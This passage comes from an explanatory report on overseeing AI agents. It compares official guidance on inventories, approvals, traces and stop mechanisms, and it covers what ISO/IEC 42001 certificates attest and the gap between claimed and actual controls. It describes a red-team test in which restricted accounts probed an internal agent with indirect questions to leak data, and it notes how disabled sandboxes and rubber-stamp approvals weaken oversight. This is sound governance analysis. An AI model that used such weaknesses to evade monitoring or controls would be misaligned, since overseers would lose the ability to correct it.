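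The framework is a good checklist, and its case studies make it more practical than most official guidance. However, the case studies are the companies' own accounts. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rate for the agent. The case studies show that some companies say they follow these practices, but not that the practices are common or that they work.

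### Practices that most guidance shares

The table compares official and industry guidance with the duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system in the EU. The OCC's framework is not binding on banks.

| Practice | Guidance that includes it | Deployer's duty under Article 26, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | IMDA, FSB | Public bodies must check that the system is in the EU database |
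| Named owner | IMDA, FSB, OCC | Assign oversight to competent people with authority |
| Least privilege | IMDA, FSB | None stated |
| Testing before release | IMDA, FSB, OCC | None stated; testing falls mainly on the provider |
| Traces | IMDA, FSB, OCC | Keep logs for at least six months |
| Human approval of high-consequence actions | IMDA, FSB, OCC (approval or supervision) | Human oversight, but not approval of each action |
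| Means to stop and undo | IMDA, FSB, OCC | Suspend use if the system may present a risk |
| Fresh approval after change | IMDA, OCC, Cloud Security Alliance | None stated |
| Incident reporting | IMDA and OCC, mainly within the organisation | Tell the provider and the authorities |

The guidance is more consistent about stopping an agent than about undoing its work. IMDA treats reversibility mainly as a factor in assessing risk. It tells organisations to prepare ways to halt an agent and switch to a fallback, but these would not recover a payment the agent had already made. Reporting also means different things in different documents. The retailer could follow IMDA's advice by reporting a failure only to its own managers, so other retailers would not learn from it.

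Under the FSB's draft, smaller or simpler institutions may apply only the relevant practices. EthicAI argues that they should apply every practice in less depth. EthicAI has the better argument, because most of the nine take little work at a small scale, even for a company that isn't a bank. The retailer's inventory is one line in a spreadsheet, and the named owner is the finance director who signed the approval. Testing and review take more time, so the company should scale them to the harm its agent could do.

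### What a certificate attests

Corporate buyers often ask suppliers for a certificate because they can't inspect every system themselves. The best-known one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation meets these requirements.

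The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, within a stated scope. EthicAI points out that it does not test whether the oversight of a particular model works. The retailer could have been certified before its engineer discovered that the daily cap reset at midnight. The auditor could have granted the certificate after finding a policy on payment limits, a responsible manager and regular reviews, without anyone reading the code that reset the cap.

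A certificate still has some value, because a company without a named owner or a procedure for changes would have trouble getting one, and preparing for the audit may reveal agents that managers had forgotten. But a buyer should check that the certificate's scope covers the product, and then ask for the product's test results.

IMDA describes a test that City Developments, a Singaporean property company, commissioned of an internal agent that answers questions from company data. Testers from the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They logged in with restricted accounts and gradually asked indirect questions about areas those accounts could not access, for example asking for a hotel's revenue as a property employee. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This test could reveal a leak that a review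 of the access policy would miss, but its result applies only to that system at that time.

Documents specific to agents fill part of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own standard before insuring them, so it could lose money if an audit misses something. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework sets conditions for giving an agent more authority. AMTSO's draft covers tests of security products. It can help a buyer choose a guardrail but does not assess how the buyer uses the product. IMDA's reading list includes the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* from OWASP, a software security organisation. This list of risks can help testers decide which attacks to try, but it provides no certification.

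Certificates can also go out of date. EthicAI warns of "autonomy creep", in which people gradually use an agent for work beyond its certified scope. If the retailer certified an agent to issue refunds and later let it issue store credit, the certificate would not cover the new task. EthicAI proposes comparing the certified scope with actual use over time. The retailer could do this by searching the traces for tools or purposes that the approval does not mention.

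### What organisations attest and what they do

EthicAI, which assesses organisations, claimed in its response to the FSB that its work reveals a gap between what they attest to and what their evidence supports. It may well have seen this problem repeatedly, but it sells the service that would close the gap, and it doesn't say in the response how many organisations it assessed, how it selected them or how many fell short. Its recommendations are framed so that a company's own auditors could carry them out, which makes them less self-serving.

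Other, narrower evidence supports the same conclusion. According to EthicAI, the ICO's research on recruitment tools found that organisations routinely called tools "decision support" when no meaningful human oversight existed. This research comes closest to EthicAI's claim because it compares how organisations described their oversight with what people actually did. EthicAI's summary does not give the sample size, and recruitment tools may differ from agents.

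Two other studies show how the gap can arise. A company can truthfully state that a person approves every command even if that person approves dangerous ones too, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. It can also list a sandbox among its controls without knowing that the sandbox is off. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of the controls they confirmed in coding agents were off until the user enabled them.

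The IAPP opinion article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* says that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also rejects an organisation chart as proof of oversight, and asks instead for the reviewer's name, what they may decide, when they must intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The article gives no sample to support its claims, but the retailer can test itself by choosing a refund from five months ago and asking an employee to produce its trace.

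Companies have reasons to promise more than they do, since customers and regulators want reassurance and a written policy is cheaper than a working control. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which EthicAI cites, 70 percent of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. But many gaps between policy and practice are probably not dishonest. For example, a manager who signs a questionnaire about the company's controls may not know that an engineer turned off a slow check.

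Small gaps also add up. If each of the nine practices works at 90 percent of the companies that claim it, and the failures are independent, the share of companies where all nine work is:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

Only about 39 percent of companies would have every practice they claim. The real share would be higher if the failures were concentrated in a few careless companies. Either way, nine ticked boxes on a questionnaire are weaker evidence than they seem that a company has all nine practices in place.

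EthicAI suggests several kinds of evidence that oversight is genuine. The organisation should define each reviewer's role, protect reviewers from commercial pressure when they disagree, and have reviewers in critical cases form a view before they see the AI's recommendation. It should judge their work by customer outcomes as well as by how many requests they processed. Someone independent should also challenge the risk classification of each use, because a department can reduce the oversight it receives by calling a use low-risk.

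An independent audit could measure the gap directly. Auditors would choose organisations at random, ask which controls each one has, and then test those controls by planting a bad request, revoking a credential or asking for an old trace. To find out whether certificates help, they could compare certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Suppose every claimed control worked at 60 percent of the certified group and 40 percent of the others. By the formula used earlier for product trials, detecting that difference would take:

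n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 94

About 94 organisations in each group would be enough, though testing the same ones before and after certification would give a better answer.

### Where the agreement ends

Organisations can agree on all nine practices and still disagree about the settings. IMDA gives no amount above which a payment needs approval, and the FSB leaves the choice to each firm, which is reasonable because firms differ in how much they can afford to lose. The guidance also does not specify how long an approval lasts, so two companies could both report that a person approves consequential actions but require new approvals at different times. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, needs new permission to edit files in each session. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, although a later command that looks suspicious needs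 new approval. The retailer requires a new approval for every large refund.

There is no standard period for keeping traces either. The EU requires at least six months for high-risk systems, and IMDA sets no period. Investigators want long records because a fraud may come to light a year later. But the retailer's traces contain customers' addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal and which data protection law may require the retailer to delete. The agent makes about 500,000 tool calls in six months. If the retailer deleted all traces older than that, the finance director would have only half the year's traces when renewing the agent's yearly approval. The retailer could keep traces of failures and disputed refunds for longer, and only totals for the rest.

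Acceptable error rates are the hardest to standardise. The Cloud Security Alliance's threshold of 99 percent accuracy is too lenient for the refund agent. It would be even less acceptable for an agent that stops people's housing benefit, and perhaps stricter than necessary for one that suggests meeting times. A universal threshold would probably do harm, because companies would stop improving once they met it. A common way to measure errors would be more useful. If every supplier reported how many planted errors its controls caught and how many good actions they blocked, each buyer could apply its own limit.

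People also mean different things when they ask for an independent supervisor. Gartner wants the software that watches an agent to come from a different supplier. According to EthicAI, Singapore's financial regulator has proposed that people who did not develop a higher-risk system should review it before launch. IMDA recommends that agents monitor other agents but doesn't require a separate supplier or model. A company could buy its monitor elsewhere and let the agent's developers approve the launch, or do the reverse, and claim independence either way. For the retailer, the separate human review is more urgent, because an engineer from outside the project found the fault in the daily cap.
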